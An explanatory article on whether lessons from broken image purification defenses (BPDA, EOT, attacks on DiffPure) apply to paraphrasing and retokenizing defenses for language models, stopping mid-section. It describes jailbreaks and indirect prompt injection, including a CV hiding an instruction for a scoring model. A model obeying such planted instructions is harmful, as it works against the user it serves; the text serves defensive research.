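# Do lessons from broken image purification defenses carry over to text rewriting defenses?

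## What are image purification and text rewriting defenses?

Image purification and text rewriting defenses protect machine learning models from inputs designed to make them fail. A purification defense transforms an image to remove adversarial changes before the image reaches a classifier, a program that assigns it a label such as "dog" or "truck". A rewriting defense changes the wording of a text, or the way software splits it into pieces, before a language model processes it. An operator can add either defense to a finished system without retraining the model. Purification came first, in the 2010s, and researchers compared the two directly in 2023.

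### Adversarial images

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) introduced the term "adversarial examples" for images deliberately altered in a way that people can't notice but that changes a neural network's prediction. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) gives the example of a network that correctly labels a photograph of a panda but mislabels a copy that looks identical to the human eye.

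Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, call an altered copy $x'$ of an image $x$ adversarial if the distance between the two is small and the classifier's label for the copy, $c(x')$, differs from the true label of the original, $c^*(x)$.

"Small" needs a number, and researchers usually take it from an $\ell_p$ norm, a family of ways to measure the size of a change $\delta = x' - x$:

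$$\|\delta\|_p = \Big(\sum_i |\delta_i|^p\Big)^{1/p}$$

With $p = 2$ this is ordinary straight-line distance. As $p$ grows, the largest entry dominates the sum, and at $p = \infty$ the norm is the largest change to any one pixel value. An $\ell_\infty$ limit of $\varepsilon$ therefore lets the attacker change every pixel value, but none by more than $\varepsilon$. Digital images commonly store each pixel value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a limit of 8/255 allows a change of up to eight steps in either direction, about 3% of the full range. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public ranking of robust classifiers, uses 8/255 for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, and 4/255 for the larger images of ImageNet.

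The limit is meant to keep the true label the same for every image inside it. Without it, an attacker could paint a truck over the dog, and the classifier would be right to change its answer. Real attackers don't have to stay within the limit. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, call the norm-limited setting "highly limited" but defend it because a system that fails inside the limit will almost certainly fail against attackers with more freedom.

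Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, use a simple model to explain why eight steps out of 255 can be enough. The model multiplies each of $n$ input values by a weight and adds up the results. If the attacker moves every input by $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction raises the sum, the total shifts by $\varepsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight. The shift grows with the number of inputs, even though the change to each input stays tiny. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 inputs (32 × 32 pixels with three color values each), so at 8/255 the total can move by about 96 times the average weight. Random noise of the same size has less effect because it mostly cancels out, while the attacker's changes all push the total in the same direction.

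Finding the right direction for every pixel takes a gradient. For each pixel value, the gradient gives the rate at which the network's error, or loss $L$, changes as that value rises. Engineers normally use gradients to adjust a network's internal numbers, its parameters $\theta$, so that the loss falls. An attacker holds the parameters fixed and adjusts the image so that the loss rises. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard attack of this kind, does so in many small steps. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write each step as

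$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$$

Here $y$ is the true label, $\alpha$ is the step size and $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of allowed changes. The attacker computes the gradient at the current image and moves every pixel value by $\alpha$ in the direction that increases the loss. The attacker then applies the projection $\Pi$, which moves any value outside the allowed range back to its edge, and repeats the process.

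Such a climb could get stuck on a low peak, so Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The peaks it reached were far apart but very similar in height, and the researchers conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. A failed PGD attack is therefore good evidence of robustness, but only if the gradients are useful. Some defenses hide useful gradients from the attacker, an effect called gradient masking, so the attack fails even though adversarial images still exist.

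These tests measure robust accuracy, the share of images that a classifier still labels correctly under attack. Strictly, an image should count only if the classifier labels it correctly under every allowed change, but checking every change is infeasible for networks of realistic size, so researchers run an attack instead. Suppose a classifier labels 90 of 100 images correctly and PGD finds adversarial versions of 40 of those. Its robust accuracy is then at most 50%, and a better attack could lower that figure further. Nearly all published robust accuracies are upper bounds of this sort. A certificate, a proof that a defense holds against every attack satisfying stated conditions, gives a lower bound, which is often well below the true value.

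### Attacks on language models

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. The word "studying" can be one token, or two, "study" and "ing". The model predicts the next token from the tokens so far, and repeats this to build its answer. Developers train the models behind chatbots to refuse certain requests, and they also build models into products that read e-mail, search the web or operate other software. This gives rise to two kinds of attack, which differ in who the attacker is.

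In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, who works against the intent of the model's designer, typically to obtain content that the model should refuse to produce (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025, *The Attacker Moves Second*). In a prompt injection, the attacker is a third party who works against the intent of the user. Greshake (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, described the indirect form, in which the attacker never interacts with the system directly but plants text in material that the system is likely to retrieve. David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre gives an example in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. A recruiter asks a model to score job applications, and one candidate hides an instruction in a CV to approve it. The recruiter meant the CV as data, but the model may follow the instruction because it receives instructions and data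 as one run of tokens and enforces no boundary between them.

Sources use these terms slightly differently. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2025), also uses "direct prompt injection" for some attacks by the user, although it agrees that in the indirect form the attacker is a third party and the user is often the victim. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Ariel Fogel of the software security group OWASP was still calling prompt injection an "unresolved problem" in June 2026.

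Researchers score these attacks by attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts in which the attacker gets the intended behavior. Defenders want a low ASR but a high robust accuracy. ASR is harder to measure, because an image has a true label to check against, while a person or program has to judge whether a model's answer amounts to the harmful behavior. A model may also comply with some forbidden requests that nobody has disguised, so an ASR means little without the rate for undisguised requests.

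### One composition for both defenses

Athalye and colleagues write many of the image defenses in a form that fits the text defenses too. Let $f$ be the model to protect and $g$ the cleaning step. The defended system is

$$\hat{f}(x) = f(g(x))$$

so that $f$ receives $g(x)$ in place of $x$. For images, $g$ is a purifier, for instance a program that removes noise. For text, $g$ is a rewriter. It may be a second language model that paraphrases the prompt, or a routine that leaves every letter in place and only splits the text into different tokens, such as "study" and "ing" where the model would normally receive "studying". NIST lists paraphrasing and retokenizing together under "input modification".

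The cleaning step $g$ has to preserve what the task depends on and destroy what the attack depends on. Doing only one of these is trivial. Returning the input unchanged preserves everything, including the attack, while returning the same gray square for every image removes every attack along with all the information the classifier uses. A usable defense lies between these extremes, and how well it can work depends on whether the task and the attack rely on different parts of the input.

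For norm-limited images they do, by construction. The limit guarantees that the attacker's change has no bearing on the true label, so a perfect purifier could throw the change away at no cost. Athalye and colleagues describe purifiers as satisfying $g(x) \approx x$: the cleaned image stays close to the original, pixel by pixel. (That closeness later proved useful to attackers as well, through a technique called backward pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA.)

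A paraphrase is close to its original in meaning, but the two may share almost no tokens. Researchers also have no agreed limit on attacks against text. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, point out that people do not usually inspect what goes into a language model, so an attacker gains little by making an attack invisible and can add as much text as the model will accept. They suggest limiting the attacker's computing budget instead of the size of the change. That may be a sensible way to run a test, but it does not guarantee that the attack and the task are separable, as the norm limit on image attacks was meant to.

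What counts as the task also depends on the attack. The rewriter works on the user's own prompt when defending against a jailbreak. The defender hopes the rewrite will state a forbidden request plainly, without whatever was suppressing the refusal, so that the model declines it. Against a prompt injection, the rewriter would work on the retrieved document. If that document were a résumé, it would have to keep the candidate's work history and remove the line addressed to the model.

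### What the attacker knows and does

To an attacker, $f(g(x))$ is a single, longer function, and how hard it is to defeat depends partly on the attacker's access. In NIST's terms, a white-box attacker knows the whole system, a black-box attacker knows little or nothing about its internals and may only be able to submit inputs and see outputs, and gray-box covers the range between. Nasr and colleagues subdivide black-box access by whether the attacker sees the probabilities the model assigns to its possible outputs or only the finished text. An attacker's access to $f$ can also differ from their access to $g$. For example, a company might run a freely downloadable paraphraser in front of a secret model, or the reverse.

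Researchers disagree about which level a test should assume. Carlini and colleagues follow Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule of cryptography that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows how it works. They let a defender keep small secrets, such as new random choices for each input, but not the design. Jain and colleagues consider white-box robustness too demanding a standard for many language model systems and treat it as an aspiration. They argue that commercial developers often keep their parameters private, and that someone who has a model's parameters doesn't need a jailbreak because they can retrain the model to stop refusing.

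A static attack is a fixed attack made without regard to the defense under test, such as a collection of jailbreak prompts that worked on earlier models. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the specific defense it must defeat. Suppose someone optimizes a string of tokens against the bare model $f$, and the string fails after passing through a paraphraser $g$. This test shows that an attack on $f$ does not work on $f(g(x))$, but it does not show whether an attack designed against $f(g(x))$ would succeed. An attacker with only black-box access can also adapt, by trying prompts, reading the replies and revising.

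Carlini and colleagues regard success against non-adaptive attacks as necessary but "of very limited utility" as evidence. This is because, as Athalye and colleagues explain, one working attack is enough to break a defense, while its designer has to show that no attack can work. Nasr and colleagues complain that language model researchers have largely forgotten this and tend to test defenses with old prompt collections, or with a generic search method that they haven't adjusted to the defense. One such method is greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which uses gradients to choose token substitutions.

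### Where the analogy comes from

Jain and colleagues at the University of Maryland took the main families of defense from computer vision and tried a simple version of each on language models. One family used a generative model, a network trained to produce realistic images, to encode a picture into a compact form and decode it again, which should remove the adversarial change. The researchers called paraphrasing the "natural analog" of this defense. Ideally, the paraphraser would preserve an ordinary instruction but fail to reproduce an adversarial token sequence accurately enough for it to keep its effect.

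*Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026), a survey, describes MaskPure, a text defense by Gietz and Kalita that extends this idea. MaskPure repeatedly blanks out random tokens and has a language model fill the gaps, an approach borrowed from diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. The survey proposes auditing MaskPure with adaptive attacks. Researchers also still use the original paraphrasing step for comparison, for example in *Be Kind, Rewrite* (2026), which applies rewriting to poisoned training data.

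Jain and colleagues knew how badly preprocessing defenses had fared in vision, but their first results with text looked better than that history would suggest. They saw two possible explanations and left open which was true. The programs that searched for adversarial text in 2023 were weak and needed a lot of computation, and stronger ones might leave language models as vulnerable as image classifiers. Alternatively, cleaning the input might be a stronger defense for text than for images.

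## How were the early image purification defenses broken?

The early purifiers mostly worked by hiding gradients. They stopped the attacks of 2017, which needed a gradient and couldn't get a useful one through the purification step. They failed once researchers worked out how to estimate the gradient.

### Compression, quilting and generative models

*Countering Adversarial Images Using Input Transformations* (Guo, Rana and colleagues, 2017) tested five ways of cleaning ImageNet photographs. Bit-depth reduction stores each color value in three bits, or eight levels. JPEG compression discards fine detail. Cropping and rescaling averages the classifier's predictions over 30 random crops. The other two methods rebuild the picture. Total variance minimization keeps a random selection of pixels and builds the smoothest image that fits them. Image quilting replaces each small patch with a similar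 one from a database of a million patches cut from clean photographs, so the finished image contains no pixels the attacker changed.

Guo and colleagues reported that the best of these defenses stopped 60% of strong gray-box attacks and 90% of strong black-box attacks. In the gray-box tests, the attacker had the classifier's parameters but knew nothing about the transformation. In the black-box tests, the researchers made adversarial images against an ordinary network, then gave them to a different network that they had retrained on transformed images. None of these attacks took the transformation into account, so all were static attacks.

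Guo and colleagues also considered better-informed attackers. They wrote that a median filter is probably a weak remedy because an attacker can compute gradients through it. Total variance minimization and quilting seemed safer to them, partly because both are very hard to differentiate. Picking a patch from a database, for instance, is a discrete choice that gives the attacker no gradient to follow. Both methods are also random, so the attacker has to find a single change that works for every image the purifier might produce. The researchers left attacks designed against their own transformations to future work.

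Other purifiers relied on generative models. Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017), in *PixelDefend*, used PixelCNN, a network that estimates how probable each pixel value is given the pixels before it. They found that adversarial images look normal to people but are improbable to PixelCNN. Their defense therefore looks for the most probable image $x^*$ near the input $x$:

$$\max_{x^*} \; p(x^*) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x^* - x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon_{\text{defend}}$$

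An exact search would take too long, so the program goes through the image one value at a time and replaces each with the most probable value in the allowed range. On CIFAR-10, with attacks limited to 8/255, this method raised an ordinary classifier's robust accuracy from 0% to 46%.

Song and colleagues also tried to attack the purifier and classifier together. They wrote out the purifier's steps as one very deep network and ran an iterative gradient attack through it. The gradients shrank to almost nothing as they passed back through the network, and the images the attack produced were identical to the originals. They took this as evidence that images that fool the combined system are hard to find.

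Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa (2018), in *Defense-GAN*, used a generative adversarial network (GAN), whose generator $G$ turns a short list of numbers $z$, called a code, into an image. They trained it only on clean images, in the hope that it would be unable to reproduce an attacker's changes. The defense looks for the code whose image best matches the input,

$$z^* = \arg\min_z \|G(z) - x\|_2^2$$

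and gives $G(z^*)$ to the classifier. The search takes 200 steps of gradient descent from each of 10 random starting points. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, four classifiers kept between 92% and 99% accuracy under white-box attack. Samangouei and colleagues credited the loop, since an attacker would have to carry the gradient back through every step of it.

### Three kinds of gradient masking

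Athalye and colleagues thought that difficulties like these were hiding a weakness. They distinguished three kinds of gradient masking that a defense's design can cause:

- Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, often because some step jumps between fixed values, as bit-depth reduction and quilting do.
- Stochastic gradients vary from run to run because the defense makes random choices. A gradient computed for one run may be little use in the next.
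- Vanishing or exploding gradients come from very long computations, such as PixelDefend's pass over every pixel. The attacker has to multiply so many rates of change together that the product shrinks toward zero or grows out of control.

Defense-GAN's original tests had already hinted at gradient masking. An attacker who can change an image without limit can turn a 3 into a 7, so a working attack should always succeed. One of the white-box attacks that Samangouei and colleagues ran had no limit, yet it changed the label less than 5% of the time on their strongest model. Athalye and colleagues suspected from this that unrolling the defense's gradient descent loop had broken the gradients.

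Athalye and colleagues then tested nine defenses from the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations, whose designers had all argued for white-box robustness without offering a certificate. Seven relied on gradient masking. The researchers broke six of those completely and one partially, while keeping to the limits the designers had set.

### Backward pass differentiable approximation

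Shattered gradients call for BPDA. Let $u = g(x)$ be the purified image and $L(u)$ the classifier's loss when it receives $u$. By the chain rule, the gradient the attacker wants is a product of two factors:

$$\nabla_x L(g(x)) = J_g(x)^{\top} \, \nabla_u L(u)\big|_{u=g(x)}$$

The second factor is the classifier's own gradient, which is still useful. The problem is $J_g$, the table of rates at which each purified value changes with each input value. If the purifier's output jumps between fixed levels, every entry in $J_g$ is zero almost everywhere, so the product is zero as well.

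However, because a purifier keeps $g(x)$ close to $x$, the attacker can pretend that $g$ returns its input unchanged. For that function $J_g$ is the identity matrix, and it drops out:

$$\nabla_x L(g(x)) \approx \nabla_u L(u)\big|_{u=g(x)}$$

The attacker purifies the current image, computes the classifier's gradient at the purified version, applies that gradient to the unpurified image, and repeats. The method also works for a purification step that isn't close to the identity function, provided the attacker can find a smooth function that approximates it.

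The attacker uses the stand-in only on the backward pass, to compute the gradient. On the forward pass, the image still goes through the real purifier, so the attacker always works from what the classifier would receive. When Athalye and colleagues used a stand-in in both directions against PixelDefend, the attack was completely ineffective. Even when BPDA works, each step is slightly inaccurate, and the attack often needs more steps.

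A one-pixel example shows why such a crude approximation can succeed. Suppose that a purifier rounds each value to the nearest quarter, that the attacker may change the pixel by up to 8/255 (about 0.031), and that the classifier's loss rises as the pixel gets brighter. The pixel starts at 0.60. The purifier rounds 0.59, 0.60 and 0.61 all to 0.50, so the true gradient is zero, and an attacker who follows it never changes the pixel. The gradient is also zero at every other value except the four where the rounding jumps, and at those it doesn't exist.

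With BPDA, the attacker computes the classifier's gradient at the purifier's output, 0.50. The gradient is positive, so the attacker raises the pixel by, say, 0.01, from 0.60 to 0.61. The purifier still returns 0.50, where the gradient is still positive, so the attacker raises the pixel to 0.62 and then to 0.63. This is past the jump at 0.625, so the purifier now returns 0.75. Changing the pixel by 0.03 has changed the classifier's input by 0.25, about eight times what the limit would allow if the attacker changed that input directly.

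Most pixels are better protected. One that starts at 0.50 can reach only 0.53, which the purifier rounds back to 0.50. But larger changes in the few pixels near a rounding threshold offset this protection. If an image's values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, about one in eight is close enough to a threshold for the attacker to push it across in the direction that raises the loss. Each of those moves by 0.25, so the average movement over all pixels is about 0.031, the same as with no purifier. In the simple model that Goodfellow and colleagues used, where the classifier adds up weighted inputs, the purifier would not weaken the attack on average. The rounding function is flat at nearly every point, but over longer distances it rises as fast as the identity function, and BPDA uses that long-run slope.

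### Averaging over random choices

Rounding always gives the same result, but total variance minimization keeps a different set of pixels on every run. An attacker who computes the gradient for one run ends up with a change fitted to that run's choices. EOT deals with this by attacking the average. If $t$ is a transformation that the defense draws at random, then

$$\nabla_x \, \mathbb{E}_t\big[L(t(x))\big] = \mathbb{E}_t\big[\nabla_x L(t(x))\big] \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla_x L(t_i(x))$$

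The equality holds because the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients. At each step, the attacker runs the defense $n$ times, computes a gradient each time and moves in the direction of their average. The attacker needs to know how the defense makes its choices, but not which choice it will make next.

One of the nine defenses randomly resized each image and padded it with zeros. Its designers had tested attacks on only a small, fixed set of resizing and padding patterns, dismissing a broader attack as "computationally impossible". Their strongest attack left the classifier with 32.8% accuracy. Athalye and colleagues used EOT to reduce that to 0%, even though they counted an attack as successful only if it fooled the classifier all ten times they tried it.

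Quilting and total variance minimization are both random and non-differentiable, so the attacker combines the two techniques. Writing $g_{r_i}$ for the purifier with random choices $r_i$, each step follows

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla_u L(u)\big|_{u=g_{r_i}(x)}$$

This combination is still in use. *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) applies it to a purifier for sound recordings, with eight random runs per step to limit computation.

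### What accuracy remained

The table compares the purifiers' original results under attack with those that Athalye and colleagues obtained. The datasets and limits differ between rows, so the table does not rank the purifiers.

| Defense | Images | Designers' result | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest transformation from Guo and colleagues | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
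| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | MNIST | 92–99% | 55% |

The two defenses in the study that didn't mask gradients were both forms of adversarial training, which trains the classifier on adversarial images and leaves the input unchanged. The version by Mądry and colleagues kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 9% for PixelDefend at the same perturbation limit. Adding PixelDefend did not make it more robust.

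Defense-GAN resisted attack longest because its purifier was imperfect. Athalye and colleagues first searched the generator's own outputs for images that were close to a real digit but misclassified. This required backpropagating through $G$ only once, which avoided the vanishing gradients. They always found such an image, with changes about one and a half times as large as an undefended classifier required. A perfect purifier would return these images unchanged, and the attack would succeed. Defense-GAN's purifier stops short of the best match, which changed the images enough to spoil the attack. Athalye and colleagues then switched to BPDA, which succeeded 45% of the time.

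Jalal, Ilyas and colleagues closed most of the gap in *The Robust Manifold Defense* (2017, revised 2019). They also searched among the generator's outputs, but averaged the loss over small random shifts of each image. This favors images that still fool the classifier after an imprecise purifier alters them slightly. Their attack cut Defense-GAN's accuracy to 3% under the same limit, and to 5% with the settings its designers had recommended.

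A purifier could also fail without masking gradients. *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses* (Athalye and Carlini, 2018) examined two more defenses on ImageNet, with changes limited to 4/255. The attacks reduced the accuracy of both to 0%. Pixel Deflection, which swaps random pixels for their neighbors and then smooths the result, required BPDA to break. The other defense was a neural network trained to remove noise. It was differentiable and not random, so Athalye and Carlini could run ordinary PGD through the denoiser and classifier together. Its designers had claimed security only against attackers who don't know about the defense. Athalye and Carlini considered that claim of little use, because any serious attacker would consider that there might be a defense.

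Some newer compression defenses have held up better. *Keep It Real* (2025) covers purifiers built from neural networks that compress and reconstruct images. One purifier, Hyperprior, did well against attacks using the true gradients, computed through the defense, but collapsed under BPDA with a more elaborate stand-in. This is the classic pattern of gradient masking. Two compressors that reconstruct more realistic images lost only a little accuracy under the same attacks. Masking doesn't seem to explain their results, because attacks using the true gradients were generally the strongest or close to it.

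### When the adaptive attack is weak

Designers responded to these failures by testing more of their new defenses with adaptive attacks. The share tested this way rose from almost none in 2017 to about a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020, according to Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. Tramèr and colleagues used existing techniques to substantially reduce the accuracy of all thirteen recent defenses they examined, most of which had come with such tests. The designers had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defense without adjusting it to their own.

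*ME-Net* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) shows how this could happen to careful researchers. Its purifier relies on the observation that a few simple patterns can nearly reproduce the grid of numbers that makes up an image. For most CIFAR-10 images, fewer than five patterns capture 90% of the content. ME-Net deletes pixels at random, then rebuilds the picture from those broad patterns using matrix estimation, a family of methods for filling in incomplete grids. The researchers hoped that an attacker's finely structured changes would not survive this process. They also trained the classifier on images processed this way.

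Yang and colleagues attacked ME-Net with BPDA for 1,000 steps to make sure the attack had converged. ME-Net kept 40.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under perturbations of up to 8/255. With adversarial training added, it kept 52.8%, compared with 45.0% for adversarial training alone. They concluded that ME-Net was the first preprocessing method to remain effective against BPDA.

Yang and colleagues also designed two attacks specifically for ME-Net. One computes a change for the reconstructed image and applies it to the original. The other restricts the change to the image's broad patterns, because ME-Net preserves those. ME-Net kept 41.5% accuracy under the first attack and 64.9% under the second, so both were weaker than plain BPDA. Yang and colleagues counted these results as further evidence of robustness. Tramèr and colleagues instead concluded that if attacks tailored to a defense do worse than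 a standard one, they are probably the wrong attacks.

The tests mishandled randomness. ME-Net deletes different pixels each time, but each step of the attack followed the gradient from a single random deletion. Yang and colleagues restarted the attack several times, but that doesn't solve the problem, because each restart follows gradients that are just as unreliable.

Tramèr and colleagues first repeated the original BPDA attack on a version of ME-Net with a faster reconstruction method and got similar results, with accuracy at 35% for ME-Net alone and 50% with adversarial training. They then averaged the gradient over 40 random deletions at each step, which lowered accuracy to 15% and 32%, respectively. The same attack reduced accuracy to 13% on a model with the slower reconstruction method behind the 40.8% figure.

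Adding ME-Net made the network less robust, since the same network keeps over 40% with adversarial training alone, compared with 32% with ME-Net. Tramèr and colleagues suspected that the classifier never learned to handle the strongest attacks because the attack used to generate its training images was too weak.

They also investigated the source of the remaining 15%. With the faster method, the purifier hardly reconstructed anything, and its output was almost identical to the images with deleted pixels. When they attacked the classifier without the purifier, they couldn't get its accuracy below 10%. Most of the remaining robustness seems to have come from training on damaged images, and little from cleaning the input.

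Another of the thirteen defenses blends each image with others before classifying it. Its designers also mishandled randomness when they attacked it, averaging the final results of several failed attacks instead of averaging the gradients within one attack. Their attack left the classifier with about 57% accuracy. Tramèr and colleagues included the blending in their attack and reduced accuracy to 43.9%, close to the 42.5% for the same classifier with no defense.

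No single attack would have worked on all thirteen defenses, but Tramèr and colleagues' conclusion that adaptive attacks cannot be automated turned out to be too strong. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) had language models attack published defenses without human help, and the most successful model broke 21% of them.

ME-Net's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was over 90% against images made to fool another network, 40.8% under BPDA and 13% under BPDA with averaging. The purifier's design and the limit on the attacker were the same each time, but the attacks differed in how well they searched for adversarial images. An attack can fail because no adversarial image exists within the limit or because the search doesn't find one. The accuracy figure alone doesn't show which happened, so a defense that blocks an optimizer may still be vulnerable to adversarial inputs.

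## Did diffusion models make image purification robust?

Diffusion models made purification more robust, but by much less than the first tests suggested. DiffPure, the best-known diffusion purifier, kept about 71% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 in its designers' tests. Better attacks, with the same limit on how much they could change each image, cut that to about 46%, and to 17% when the attacker could try each image repeatedly.

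### How DiffPure works

A diffusion model generates images by removing noise. It trains on pictures with known amounts of random noise added and learns to estimate that noise. To create a new picture, it starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time. In *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022) turned this process into a purifier by starting from a noisy copy of the input instead.

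DiffPure first adds noise to the possibly adversarial image $x_a$, up to a chosen time $t^*$ between 0 and 1:

$$x(t^*) = \sqrt{\alpha(t^*)}\,x_a + \sqrt{1-\alpha(t^*)}\,\epsilon$$

Here $\epsilon$ is noise drawn from a normal distribution, and $\alpha(t^*)$ falls from 1 toward 0 as $t^*$ grows, so the image fades while the noise gets stronger. DiffPure then runs the learned denoising process from $t^*$ back to 0 and gives the result to an ordinary classifier. Denoising adds fresh noise at each step, so the same input produces a slightly different output every time.

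For CIFAR-10, Nie and colleagues set $t^*$ to 0.1. With the usual noise schedule, this multiplies the image by about 0.95 and adds noise with a standard deviation of about 0.32, for pixel values from −1 to 1. On the 0–255 scale, that standard deviation is about 41, roughly five times the attacker's limit of 8. The noise should drown out the attacker's change but leave the large shapes visible enough for the model to restore the picture.

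Nie and colleagues proved that adding noise brings the distributions of clean and adversarial images closer together, which favors a large $t^*$, but noise also erases the content that the classifier needs. In one set of tests, raising $t^*$ from 0.075 to 0.1 increased robust accuracy from 77.4% to 81.4% while lowering accuracy on ordinary images from 91.0% to 89.0%. If $t^*$ rises too far, robust accuracy falls too, because the purifier starts to erase the object itself.

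Those tests used BPDA. Nie and colleagues tested DiffPure with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, averaging gradients over 20 random purifications at each step. With pixel changes limited to 8/255, accuracy was lower, at 70.6%, but still about five percentage points above the best adversarially trained classifier of the same design without extra training data. On ImageNet, with a limit of 4/255, DiffPure's accuracy was 40.9%.

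### Why the first attacks were weak

DiffPure is differentiable end to end, so in principle an attacker doesn't need BPDA, but computing the gradient takes a lot of memory. To apply the chain rule, a program normally stores the intermediate values of every layer it has run. Each denoising step runs a deep neural network, so memory use grows in proportion to the number of steps. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, could fit only 20 denoising steps into 40 gigabytes, while DiffPure's CIFAR-10 version runs about 100.

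Nie and colleagues got around this with the adjoint method, which treats denoising as a continuous process described by a differential equation. The program solves a second equation from the purified image back toward the noisy one. This computes the gradient and reconstructs the earlier images, so the program doesn't have to store them. The gradient would be exact if the computer could solve both equations exactly, but it solves them in finite steps, and the errors distort the gradient.

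Lee and Kim showed how much gradient accuracy can matter by testing SODEF, a defense that is not based on diffusion and is small enough for exact gradients. With SODEF, the classifier's accuracy was 57.8% when the attacker used the less accurate adjoint method and 49.3% when the attacker used exact gradients. Its accuracy without SODEF was 53.7%, so the adjoint method made SODEF look helpful when it actually lowered accuracy.

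Lee and Kim attacked DiffPure using what they call a surrogate process. A diffusion model can remove the same amount of noise in many small steps or a few large ones. The attacker computes gradients through a version of the purifier with few steps, which fits in memory, and tests the finished image on the full version. Like BPDA, this method computes gradients on an approximation, but the approximation is the same diffusion model run with fewer steps.

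They also replaced AutoAttack with PGD, using gradients averaged over random purifications, and found PGD considerably stronger. With the surrogate gradients, DiffPure's robust accuracy was 63.6% under AutoAttack and 46.8% under PGD.

### Attacks with better gradients

*DiffAttack* (Kang, Song and Li, 2023) introduced a way to compute gradients through every denoising step. It saves only the image produced at each step. Working backward from the last step, it reruns each step from a saved image, computes the gradient through that step and frees the memory before moving on. This needs little more memory than a single step, but it runs each step twice.

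Kang and colleagues also worried that the gradient would vanish or explode over such a long computation. They therefore gave the attack a second objective, which pushes each image in the denoising process away from the image with the same amount of noise in the noising process. This provides a signal at many points in the purification instead of only at the classifier. On ImageNet, their attack reduced DiffPure's accuracy from 40.9% to 28.1% within the original limit of 4/255.

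In *ADBM*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2024) dropped the extra objective and ran plain PGD with full gradients for 200 steps, using 20 random purifications per step. They then checked whether a larger attack would do better. Accuracy was 45.8% with the original settings, 45.6% with twice as many purifications, and 46.2% with twice as many steps. These differences are well within the random variation between runs.

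In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) found errors in the earlier programs for computing full gradients. One was a rounding error that made the program rerun each denoising step at a slightly different time from the original. Some programs also failed to reproduce the original random noise, which matters for purifiers that use the input image to guide each step. Earlier attacks had also often averaged over too few purifications because they ran them one at a time.

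The table gives the results for DiffPure on CIFAR-10, all with changes limited to 8/255. "Before" is the earlier figure each team compared its result with. The smaller and larger classifiers are two sizes of the same network design.

| Attack | Classifier | Random purifications per step | How the test scored each image | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and Kim | Smaller | 20 | One purification | 74.4% | 46.8% |
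| Kang and colleagues | Smaller | Several | One purification | 70.6% | 46.9% |
| Kang and colleagues | Larger | Several | One purification | 71.3% | 45.3% |
| Li and colleagues | Larger | 20 | One purification | 51.1% | 45.8% |
| Kassis and colleagues | Larger | 10 | Lost if any of 10 purifications failed | 36.9% | 17.2% |
| Kassis and colleagues | Larger | 10 | Majority vote of 10 purifications | – | 39.5% |

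The results with one purification agree closely, although the teams computed gradients in different ways. Kassis and colleagues also ran such a test with only ten attack steps and got 48.1%. Most of these teams used a few hundred test images, so gaps of two or three points mean little. About 46% therefore seems a fair estimate of DiffPure's accuracy when each image is purified once and the attacker relies on gradients.

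DiffPure's accuracy under attack is lower than claimed, but well above the 0% of an ordinary classifier and the 9% of PixelDefend at this limit. Adversarial training does better. In Lee and Kim's tests, the best adversarially trained classifiers kept 66% accuracy at the smaller size and 70% at the larger one, compared with 47% and 51% for DiffPure.

Lee and Kim also tried putting a diffusion purifier in front of an adversarially trained classifier, a combination that Nie and colleagues had found helpful. When they attacked it with better gradients, the purifier made the classifier less robust. One classifier's accuracy under attack was 69.0% on its own and 58.2% behind the purifier. ME-Net had the same problem.

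Some other purifiers lost far more. GDMP steers the denoising to keep the result similar to the input. Its accuracy fell from 75.6% under BPDA to 24.1% under Lee and Kim's attack. The steering contributed to the low accuracy, since the same purifier without it kept 38.4%. A version that steered by a different similarity measure had the highest accuracy of the three on ordinary images but kept only 6.9% under attack. DISCO, a non-diffusion purifier that uses a neural network to predict clean color values, fell from 47.2% to 0%.

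### How many tries does the attacker get?

Because DiffPure is random, the same adversarial image may fool the classifier on one run and fail on the next. Suppose an image fools the classifier in 10% of runs. A test that purifies it once will probably count it as correctly classified, but an attacker who submits it ten times has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once ($1 - 0.9^{10}$).

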